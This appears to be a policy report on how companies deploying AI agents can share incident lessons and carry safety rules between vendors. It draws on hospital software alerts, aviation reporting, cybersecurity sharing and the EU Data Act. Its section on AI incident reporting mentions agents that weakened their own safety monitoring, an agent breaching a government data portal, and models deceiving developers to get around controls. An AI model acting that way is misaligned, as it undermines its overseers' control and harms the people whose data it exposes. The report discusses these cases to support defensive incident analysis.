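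Madsen's data couldn't show how the mines learned. He suspected that a death reminded miners to take more care with the procedures they already had. If so, they may have learned no new rule from the accident. He also thought mines forgot because 37% of their employees left each year and took their memories with them. A rule that software enforces doesn't depend on anyone's memory, which is a reason to turn lessons into configuration and to keep that configuration when a company changes vendor.

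### Secrecy in hospital software

Doctors use electronic health records to read patients' notes and order drugs. The software compares each order with a set of rules and can warn the doctor or block the order, much as a policy engine checks an agent's tool calls. Vendors supply the software, hospitals adjust many of the rules, and replacing a system is slow and expensive. Developers have also tried to make such rules portable, for example with Arden Syntax. The main difference is that these rules check a trained person's decisions instead of an AI agent's.

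For years, contracts made it harder for hospitals to warn each other about software faults, a problem Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in *JAMA* in 2009. "Hold harmless" clauses shifted liability from vendors to hospitals and clinicians, even if they had followed the vendor's instructions. The justification was that a trained professional should catch the software's mistakes. Confidentiality clauses could stop a hospital from telling others what had gone wrong.

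The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, warned in a 2012 report that such clauses limited what users could share about risky screens, including screenshots. Screenshots can matter a great deal when the fault is a confusing layout, such as a dose box that appears beside the wrong patient's name. In 2015 the news outlet Politico obtained 11 contracts with large vendors and reported that all but one could keep substantial information from the public. Vendors said they rarely used the clauses, and only to protect intellectual property.

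A common format for rules would not have changed these contracts. Congress dealt with them directly in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, a company that wants certification for its health software may not restrict what people say about the software's usability, security or interoperability, or about their experiences with it. Vendors need the certification because hospitals can lose Medicare money if they use uncertified systems.

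Under federal rules issued in 2020, users may share screenshots, although a vendor can forbid them to alter the images and can protect some material, such as another company's content. A vendor may not restrict reports of hazards to government agencies or patient safety organisations, or enforce clauses in older contracts that conflict with the rules. A retailer could ask its agent vendor for similar terms that let it publish a description of a failure, a picture of the approval screen and a test that reproduces the problem.

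### National tests of medication alerts

US hospitals can check their drug-order alerts with a test run by the Leapfrog Group, an employers' organisation that promotes safer healthcare. Hospital staff enter fictitious patients into the software they use every day. A clinician then orders drugs for these patients and records whether the system warns about or blocks the dangerous orders, such as one for a drug to which the patient is allergic. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and it disqualifies hospitals whose systems raise too many alerts on those.

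*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average hospital caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, hospitals caught 98.4% of orders that conflicted with an allergy but only 33.2% of those that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The scores seem to reflect real safety, because an earlier study cited in the paper found that every 5% increase in the score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions.

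The choice of vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in scores. Adding hospital characteristics such as size, ownership and location raised this to 14.6%. How each hospital set its alerts was probably a large part of the remaining 85%, but the quality of its data, its staff's effort and chance would also have contributed. At least one hospital with each of the nine leading vendors got a perfect score, so good protection was possible with all of those products.

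Vendors still mattered. Hospitals using the best-scoring vendor averaged 67.4%, while those using the worst averaged 53.4%. Despite this 14-point gap, vendor choice can explain little of the variation if hospitals with the same vendor differ from each other even more.

*Assessing the safety of electronic health records* (Holmgren, Co and colleagues, 2020) examined the effect of repeated testing in an overlapping set of 1,527 hospitals. The average score rose from 54.0% in 2009 to 61.6% in 2016. Hospitals averaged 55.2% on their first annual test and 70.3% on their eighth. After adjustment for other factors, each additional year of testing was associated with a gain of 1.9 percentage points. Hospitals that care about safety may be more likely to keep taking the test, and some may have learned to do well on it without becoming much safer.

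This is still encouraging evidence for sharing tests. The test checks each hospital's software against other hospitals' past mistakes and shows which categories it handles badly. It doesn't supply a rule or the correct answer to each question, so the hospital has to find and fix the gap in its own system. Retailers could do the same with cases such as the three simultaneous payments, whichever vendors they used.

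### The same rules in different hospitals

Many hospitals buy their drug safety rules from a separate company and connect them to whichever record system they use. This is close to what supporters of portable agent policies want. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026), Co, Strasberg and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a database of such rules, by itself with every alert switched on, then compared its results with those of hospitals that used it in 2018.

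| Type of dangerous order | Database with every alert on | Average hospital using it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal orders of any type | 100% | 81.2% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24.2% to 100% overall. Co and colleagues also studied 358 hospitals over three years and found that the record vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation. This could offer some support for portability, because the vendor seems to matter less when hospitals get their rules from the same source. But 77% of these hospitals used one record vendor, which makes differences between vendors harder to detect.

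The shared rules did not give the hospitals equal protection, partly because hospitals switch alerts off. Doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them, so hospitals raise the threshold for an alert or remove whole categories. Some of those decisions are sensible. The configuration that scored 94% might give too many unnecessary warnings for a busy ward to tolerate, but Co and colleagues didn't measure how many it would produce. Two of the five researchers work for the database's maker, which has an interest in attributing poor results to hospitals' settings.

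Missing facts are another reason. The database can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but many hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy records up to date, and the alert can't appear if a patient's pregnancy isn't recorded. A shared refund policy would have the same weakness at a retailer whose agent couldn't tell which accounts belonged to employees.

Local changes can also add protection. The database caught only half of the orders for a drug by the wrong route, while hospitals caught almost all of them. Some hospitals had removed the dangerous routes from the menu. For example, doctors there can order the cancer drug vincristine only for delivery into a vein, because an injection into the spine can kill. If those hospitals had replaced their own settings with the shared rules, they would have become less safe in this respect.

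Hospitals' scores can still differ when they use the same record system and the same rules. Co and colleagues cite preliminary results from the 2024 test for two healthcare organisations whose hospitals shared both. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% across one organisation's 17 hospitals, and from 26% to 89% across the other's 16. These tests took place after the Cures Act rules on secrecy came into force, but they can't show whether the Cures Act rules helped because there was no comparison group.

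This suggests that each company using a shared agent policy would still have to connect it to its own data and test it in its own deployment. Co and colleagues expect AI-based decision support to vary even more than fixed rules, because local data will affect its performance and its behaviour can drift over time.

### How to test the claim for AI agents

Agent research from 2025 and 2026 compares permission settings, guardrail models and agent clients, but none of it appears to measure whether lock-in leads companies to repeat each other's incidents. An experiment could test the part of the claim that concerns formats.

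Researchers would recruit several hundred companies that use payment agents from different vendors. They would choose a dozen hazards from real incidents and run each one against a copy of every company's agent, with simulated money. When an agent failed, they would randomly assign the company to one of four groups for that hazard:

- no information until the end of the study;
- a plain description of the incident;
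- the description and a rule in one vendor's own format;
- the description and the same rule in a portable format.

The researchers would test the agents again after 90 days with new versions of each hazard. They would also include legitimate payments, so that a company couldn't pass by blocking everything. Only hazards with limited consequences could go in the first group, since it would be wrong to leave companies exposed to a serious danger.

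Comparing the first two groups would show how much companies gain just from hearing about an incident, and comparing the last two would show how much the format matters. Suppose that, among companies whose vendor doesn't use the proprietary format, 40% fix the problem when they get the rule in that format and 55% when they get the portable version. If the vendor's own customers do equally well with either version, the proprietary format lowers the other companies' fix rate by 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the study would need about 170 of these other companies in each of the two groups. It could recruit fewer companies by assigning each one to different groups for different hazards.

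This experiment gives companies the lessons, so it can't show whether lock-in discourages them from sharing lessons. To test that, researchers could wait for a vendor to adopt a common format, then compare its customers with those of vendors that hadn't, before and after the change, counting how often an incident recurred after the first company reported it. Vendors that adopt a common format may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison would need several vendors that adopted it at different times. It would also need reliable incident reports, which companies may be reluctant to provide.

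A smaller study could follow companies that change vendor. Researchers would collect a test for each incident a company had already fixed and run the tests on its old and new agents. Some companies would have carried their rules over in a common format, and others would have rewritten them by hand. If old failures returned less often at the companies that used the common format, portability would be helping companies keep what they had learned.

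## What can incident-sharing schemes in other industries teach?

A company can learn from another's accident only if somebody reports it, and reporting can bring fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation and cybersecurity have built schemes to reduce those risks. US aviation collects confidential accounts of mistakes, while cybersecurity companies exchange signs of attack and the rules that detect them. In both fields, results have depended more on who contributes and whether reports contain enough detail to act on than on a common format.

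### Confidential reports in aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United did not share the warning outside the company. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976.

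The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew, dispatchers and drone operators can therefore report incidents, including their own mistakes, to an agency that neither employs nor regulates them.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and may phone a reporter to clear up details. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroys the original report after processing. It also removes company names, according to NASA (2021). Reports that the analysts have examined in full go into a public database without these names.

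The FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports, and monthly intake had grown from about 400 at first to 8,841. NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. ASRS can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it alerts an organisation that can act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same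 holding pattern, and arranged a correction.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of hazards, because it also depends on how reports are collected and who has reason to file them. Controllers used to send about 1% of ASRS reports. Their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after a new reporting programme began to forward their reports, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The penalty waiver probably skews the reports too, because a pilot who has broken a rule has more reason to file than one who has only noticed a confusing sign.

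Staffing has also limited what NASA could learn from the reports. When Linda Connell directed ASRS, about 10 part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%, according to InvestigateWest. Language models could now do much of the sorting. NASA's figures count reports and alerts, not prevented accidents, so they don't measure how much safer ASRS has made flying.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) spreads lessons without portable rules, partly because airlines use the same airports and charts, so one correction protects all of them. When retailers write their own refund policies, correcting one policy doesn't protect the other retailers.

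The penalty waiver would also be harder to copy. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them. A retailer whose agent has overpaid customers probably worries more about its reputation, its insurer and its contract with the vendor, none of which a regulator controls.

### Cybersecurity groups and the 2015 Act

Since the late 1990s the US government has encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies such as banks or power suppliers warn each other about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

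That protection has been unstable since the Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has kept renewing it for short periods in government funding bills, with several lapses. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a provision against government pressure on social media companies. The current expiry date is 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

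Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the Act first expired. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Existing members may trust each other enough to continue, or expect Congress to restore the protection retroactively.

The Act also led to new sharing tools. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* notes that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat data. In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service where participants exchange "indicators", such as the internet address of an attacker's server, and "defensive measures", which are ways to detect or stop an attack. The service uses a common format, STIX, that many vendors'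 security products can read.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has audited the service several times. The table uses figures from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
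| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Two organisations caused most of the swings in the number of items shared. Sharing collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped participating. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined and provided 89% of the items in the public collection. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each remaining participant.

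Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. Participants interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) said that most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. An internet address is of limited use to a company that doesn't know what the attacker was doing there or whether blocking it would cut off real customers. Participants who spoke to the auditors for the 2025 report found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations approached gave feedback.

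This precedent is discouraging for supporters of a common format for agent policies. The service was free, used a standard format and gave its users legal protection, yet it lost two-thirds of its participants in four years. The auditors blamed weak recruitment, inadequate staffing and limited software, so a better-run service might have kept more participants.

Congress also passed a law in 2022 that requires companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but the rule that would put it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA has meanwhile added fields to its incident form for the attacker's techniques, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Those fields could supply some of the context that bare indicators lack.

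### When rivals share and when they free ride

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that each choose how much to spend on security. A company keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. If a second company shares what it has learned, the first can reach the same level of security for less money.

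Suppose two retailers each want $90,000 worth of research into agent failures, and half of what each learns is useful to the other.

| Who shares | Retailer A spends | Retailer B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Both | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Only B | $45,000 | $90,000 |

When both retailers share, each spends 60,000 dollars on research and gets another 30,000 dollars' worth from its rival. If retailer A stops sharing, retailer B has to spend the full 90,000 dollars on its own research. A can then use half of that research and spend only 45,000 dollars itself. Each retailer therefore has a reason to keep its research secret while using the other's, but if both do so, both spend the full 90,000 dollars. Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing agreements need incentives to sustain them.

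Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming that customers buy more when security is better. In their model, two rivals compete on price. Sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, so when one company does more, the other has a reason to do more too. Sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, because it softens price competition. Larger companies also gain more from it.

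Which model fits refund agents depends on what customers and criminals do after an incident. If shoppers who read about one agent's mistake stop trusting all shopping agents, the whole industry gains by preventing the next one. Embarrassing failures such as leaked customer data probably work more like this. Fraud is probably more like a second case, in which fraudsters move on to the retailer with the weakest policy and a retailer may prefer its rivals to keep weak policies.

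Free riding seems to explain why the government service relies on one contributor, but companies may also have left because they got little from it. A sharing group can discourage free riding by requiring members to contribute, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. A group that shares AI agent incidents could require each member to submit a set number of tested incidents a year. It would have to judge their quality, or members would meet the quota with trivial ones.

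### Sigma and the sharing of defences

Security teams also share the rules they use to spot attacks. Most large organisations collect their computers' logs in a monitoring product and search them for suspicious events, but each product has its own query language. Around 2017, the security specialists Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke began publishing Sigma, a shared format for these searches. An analyst writes a rule once, and a converter turns it into a query for Splunk, Elastic, Microsoft Sentinel or another product. Sigma's public collection contains more than 3,000 rules.

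A simple rule might look for misuse of `certutil`, a Windows program for managing security certificates that attackers also use to download files. The rule has three main parts:

- the log source, which here is records of programs starting on Windows;
- the detection, which matches records where the program is `certutil.exe` and the command contains "urlcache";
- notes for the analyst, such as the severity and likely causes of false alarms.

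The converter has to translate field names as well as syntax. One product may store the command in a field called `CommandLine`, and another in `process.command_line`. If the converter uses the wrong name, the new product may accept the query and search a field that doesn't exist. The search then finds nothing, which looks to the analyst like an absence of suspicious activity. The search also comes back empty if the organisation never collected that type of log.

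Other failures come from differences between the products. Sigma ignores capitalisation by default, but some products don't, so an attacker could evade a badly converted rule by typing `CertUtil`. Sigma can also describe patterns across several events, such as ten failed logins in five minutes, but some converters can't translate those rules. That failure is safer because the analyst sees an error message and knows the rule is missing.

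Agent policies can fail silently in the same way. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so a "forbid" rule that refers to a missing field blocks nothing. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake beforehand if it has an accurate description of the tool's fields. A converter for agent policies should therefore validate the rules in a similar way, then test each restriction with one action it should block.

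Sigma's wide use is good evidence that a small, open format can spread defences across competing products. There is less evidence about how well the rules work. In 2024 Rafael Uetz and colleagues tested a set of widely used Sigma rules and found that attackers could easily evade almost half of them, for example by writing the same command differently. Those weaknesses were in the rules themselves, so even a perfect conversion would have preserved them. Attackers can also practise against public rules, though defenders can find and repair the gaps.

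An overly broad Sigma rule also does less harm than an overly broad permission rule, because it only raises false alerts that waste an analyst's time, while the permission rule blocks real refunds. A retailer could start by sharing rules that search agent logs for known failures, such as several payments within a second that together exceed a cap. Other retailers could run these rules on past logs without risk to customers, then decide whether to block such payments.

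### AI incident reporting in late 2026

The EU and California both require some AI companies to report incidents, but mainly to governments. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Serious incidents include those that cause death, major property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights.

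The Act also requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for systems of this kind. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

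California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Other companies could learn from it, but it probably won't contain enough detail for them to change a policy.

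Federal guidance is broader but voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which recommends ten practices. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

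It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. The agencies also define near-misses, which ASRS has long collected. But they treat an action that follows a prompt injection as "instructed", even when the instruction came from an attacker. If a customer used hidden text to make the refund agent pay out money, this would not count as a control incident, although the retailer's competitors would want to know about it.

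In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Ariel Parnes argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance tells operators to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders' reports, but nothing requires them to do so. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

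OpenAI has also published its own incidents. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. To check for the same weakness, a deployer would need to know what the instructions were and which permission let the agents change the monitoring.

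In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Healey urges policymakers to tie cyber reporting to specific public purposes. Separating purposes is useful for AI too. A government can monitor large dangers with a brief report of who was harmed and how badly, but another deployer needs to know how the agent was configured. None of these reporting duties would make the deployer that had the incident publish its configuration.

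### A record that another deployer could use

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incidents isn't enough to learn from them or reduce risk. Somebody also has to work out what caused them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify three kinds of information that help: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this information for investigators.

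The record below applies their advice to the retailer whose agent made three simultaneous payments. It adds the safety configuration in force, the fix and a test. It gives amounts as percentages of the cap, so the retailer doesn't have to reveal the cap itself.

| Part of the record | Entry | How another deployer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Three payments, each 40% of the daily cap, went out within a second | Search its own logs for the same pattern |
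| Activity log | The engine approved the third payment before the first had finished | Identify timing as the cause |
| Trigger | Three ordinary requests, with no sign of an attack | Rule out prompt injection |
| System | Agent client, model and policy engine, with exact versions | Check whether it uses the same product |
| Tools | The payment tool takes up to four seconds to confirm a payment | Compare the delay with its own tool's |
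| Policy in force | "Completed payments today, plus this one, must not exceed the cap" | Look for "completed" in its own rules |
| Other settings | The client may make several tool calls at once; payments under the cap need no approval | See which other safeguards could have stopped the payments |
| Failed assumption | Each payment finishes before the next request | Ask whether this holds in its own deployment |
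| Fix | Count requested payments toward the cap | Write the same rule in its own format |
| Test | Request three such payments at once; the first two succeed and the third fails | Run it before and after the change |

The policy and log entries matter most, because they show that the engine approved all three payments and the model never had to break a rule. Without them, a reader might conclude that the model had ignored the cap, and respond by adding a sterner instruction to the prompt.

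The retailer can't complete the record alone, because the vendor may be the only one who knows which model version was running or whether an update had changed how the client handles simultaneous calls. A contract should require the vendor to supply those details after an incident and let the customer publish them. The retailer should also save its full logs outside the vendor's product, since a short public record may not contain everything an investigator needs.

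*AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident, tries to contain the damage and then generates a guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers tested it on agents that write code, agents that operate a computer and agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. They judged each rule by whether it prevented the same incident in later runs. A rule that passes this test might still be too narrow for another company, or block legitimate work there.

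A competitor with a different vendor could start by running the test in the retailer's record. If its agent refuses the third payment, the competitor can keep its policy as it is. If all three payments go through, the competitor can give a model the failed assumption, the fix and its own policy, and ask for a corrected rule in its own format. It should then run the test again, along with a day of ordinary payments, before the new rule goes live.

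## Can the law require portability, and have such rules worked?

A retailer that changes vendors needs to take its own rules along, and in the European Union it probably has a legal right to do so. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires cloud providers to let customers move their data and settings to a competitor. The Act doesn't require the new vendor to apply those settings, or to interpret them as the old one did. This matters because earlier portability laws worked best for things that mean the same everywhere, such as telephone numbers.

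### What a customer can take

The switching rules in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Data Act* (2023) cover "data processing services", which roughly means cloud computing. Providers outside the EU must comply if they serve customers inside it. Customers can move:

- exportable data, meaning the service's input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use generates or helps to generate;
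- digital assets, meaning items in digital form, such as applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the old provider.

Recital 83 lists metadata about "the configuration of settings, security, and access and control rights management" among the digital assets. That describes a permission policy quite well. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. The article that defines digital assets doesn't mention settings, though its wording is broad enough to include them.

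Exportable data excludes trade secrets of the provider or a third party, and data protected by intellectual property rights. Providers also don't have to hand over digital assets protected in either way. Recital 82 also excludes data about the service's security if exporting it would expose the provider to attack. A vendor could cite this to withhold its built-in rules for spotting prompt injection. It would have a weaker case for withholding the retailer's own refund limit, which protects the retailer's money.

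The contract must list every category of data and digital assets that the customer can move and every category of internal data that the provider will withhold as a trade secret. The retailer can therefore check before signing whether the contract lets it move its approval rules.

### Deadlines, charges and technical duties

The contract can't require more than two months' notice of a switch. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the old service running, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. If the retailer gave notice on 1 March 2027, the notice period would end by 1 May and the move by 31 May, and the retailer could retrieve its data until at least 30 June. A provider that can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months for the move.

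The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. This may be the most useful right for safety, because the retailer could keep the old agent running while it tests the new one. It would have to pay both vendors in the meantime.

Providers may currently charge for switching, but only to recover their costs. From 12 January 2027 they can't charge for the steps the Act requires of them, such as transferring data out. The ban doesn't cover ordinary service fees, penalties for ending a contract early or the customer's own work. If the retailer's 400 rules average 500 characters each, the file is about 200 kilobytes and costs almost nothing to transfer. The retailer would still have to pay for rewriting and testing the rules, which came to 40,000 dollars in the earlier example.

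The technical duties depend on what the provider supplies. A company that supplies only infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence" with the new provider. This means that the features both services share give materially comparable results from the same input. A retailer would similarly want a portable refund rule to give the same verdict on the same request.

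But providers of software and development platforms don't have that duty. They must offer free open interfaces and comply with common EU standards within about a year of the standards' official listing. If no standard is listed, they must export the customer's exportable data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format. The article on format mentions only exportable data, so the retailer has a reason to argue that its rules are input data as well as digital assets.

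Under the Act, future standards should address "policy portability", a term from an international standard for cloud computing. There, it mainly concerns compliance with the laws and organisational rules that apply at both ends of a move. The term might extend to an agent's permissions, but it doesn't clearly require a common format for them.

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2024, updated January 2026), the Commission will map existing standards and then adopt a legal act before it adds any of them to the official list. The proposed formats for agent permissions are probably too new to be early candidates.

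### The refund agent under the Data Act

The rules probably cover the agent platform if the retailer can sign up online and start or expand the service without much help from the vendor. The European Commission says they apply to such software services, as well as to infrastructure and development platforms, but its guidance isn't binding and doesn't represent its official position.

Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* calls the definition's scope "genuinely contested". Lawyers disagree about whether it depends on the underlying infrastructure or the service the customer receives, and the answer could determine whether many software services are covered. An agent that the vendor's engineers spend months installing might fall outside the definition because it needs too much work from the provider. A coding agent's client that runs on a laptop is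 ordinary software, but the online model behind it may be a covered service.

The ban on switching charges and the duty to follow common standards don't apply to a custom-built service if most of its main features were made for one customer and the provider doesn't sell it broadly. Test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from all the switching rules, so a retailer that writes 400 rules during a trial shouldn't rely on the Act to get them back.

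The table gives a plausible reading of which parts the retailer could take if the platform is covered. No court appears to have ruled on any of these items for an AI agent.

| Part of the configuration | Likely position | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rules and network limits | The retailer can take them as settings, and perhaps as input data | Whether the vendor can claim rights in workflows that its engineers wrote |
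| Approval thresholds and list of supervisors | The retailer can take them, subject to privacy law | The approval screen and queue belong to the vendor |
| Agent accounts and access rights | The retailer can take the settings | Copying live keys is risky, so it should issue new ones |
| Written instructions | The retailer can take its own text | The vendor can probably withhold its own system message |
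| Guardrail threshold | The retailer can take the number it chose | The number may mean little with another model |
| Logs and past approvals | The retailer can take them as output data and metadata | Detailed scores might reveal the vendor's trade secrets |
| Tests | The retailer can take those it wrote | The vendor may own the others |
| Trained reviewer | The vendor can keep it | A summary of this retailer's habits could fall on either side |

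**Must the new vendor honour the rules?** The Act doesn't require it to. The Act's technical duties cover only the old provider's own service. All parties, including the new provider, must cooperate in good faith to make the switch effective, and under recital 85 the customer and the new provider are responsible for uploading the data. But good faith doesn't require a vendor to build an approval step that its product lacks. According to the European Commission, the old provider doesn't have to help rebuild the service at the destination either. If the export arrives intact but the new agent treats "500" as a daily total, both vendors may still have complied with the Act.

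Greenberg Traurig notes that it's unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data. A retailer with two years left on its contract might get its rules back and still owe the vendor two years of fees.

National authorities enforce the Act. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency has handled complaints under a national law that took effect on 30 May 2026, so the retailer could at least ask it to look into a missing export.

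### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of digital reforms. The changes had not become law by early December 2026, and the existing switching rules still applied.

The Commission wants to relax the rules for contracts concluded on or before 12 September 2025. Until such a contract expires, most switching duties would not apply to custom-made services or to services from small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Neither exemption would cover infrastructure, and the limits on switching charges would still apply to both.

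"Custom-made" here is broader than "custom-built". The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from 29 May, describes custom-made services as those in which the provider has adapted most features to a customer's needs, and which that customer couldn't use without the changes. An agent platform with heavily adapted workflows could qualify even if the vendor sells the basic product to everyone.

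The exemptions would probably affect older cloud software more than agents, because many companies adopted agents after the cut-off date. If the retailer signed a three-year contract with a start-up in August 2025, the start-up could be exempt from most switching duties until August 2028. If the retailer signed it in October 2025 instead, the current rules would apply.

The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their June draft had kept the Commission's two exemptions and let providers charge proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. The May draft had allowed such penalties only if they didn't obstruct switching. The June provision would make penalties easier to enforce, though the European Parliament and Council of the EU had already accepted them in a recital in 2023.

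Parliament may reject the exemptions. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that draft opinions in two of its committees would delete both, because they could prolong lock-in and encourage providers to relabel standard products as custom-made. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, wants any exemptions to be "time-limited and narrow".

Trade secrets are the other main dispute. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) lists their protection as part of the Council's October position. But the disputed articles concern data from connected products, such as cars and farm machinery. Under the Commission's proposal, manufacturers could refuse to share such data if there were a high risk of trade secrets leaking to countries with weaker protection. That change wouldn't directly affect a retailer leaving an agent platform, because the cloud-switching rules have their own exclusions.

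The Council can now negotiate with Parliament, but Parliament has no agreed position. *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December statement from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that disagreements within the EPP, the largest political group, had paused Parliament's negotiations. Industry groups had predicted in June that Parliament wouldn't adopt a position before early 2027.

### Telephone numbers

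The Data Act's switching rules are too new to judge by their results, so older laws provide better evidence. In the United States, a business once had to give up its toll-free 800 number if it changed telephone company, which was a serious loss if it had printed the number in its catalogues and advertisements. From May 1993, regulators required telephone companies to let customers keep these numbers. Each call then triggered a lookup in a shared database to find which company served the number.

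A 2007 study by the economist Brian Viard examined how making toll-free numbers portable affected prices. When a company charges old and new customers the same amount, switching costs can push prices either way. The toll-free market was growing fast, so competition for new customers should have kept prices low before the change. Viard found that AT&T and its rival MCI nevertheless reduced their margins once numbers became portable, which showed that lock-in had been keeping prices up.

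Mobile numbers became portable in the United States in November 2003. In 2011 the economist Minjung Park found that within seven months, average prices had fallen by about 1% for the plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. Other changes in a fast-moving market may explain some of these declines. If agent vendors behaved the same way, a large retailer would gain more from portability than a small one, because vendors would compete harder for its business.

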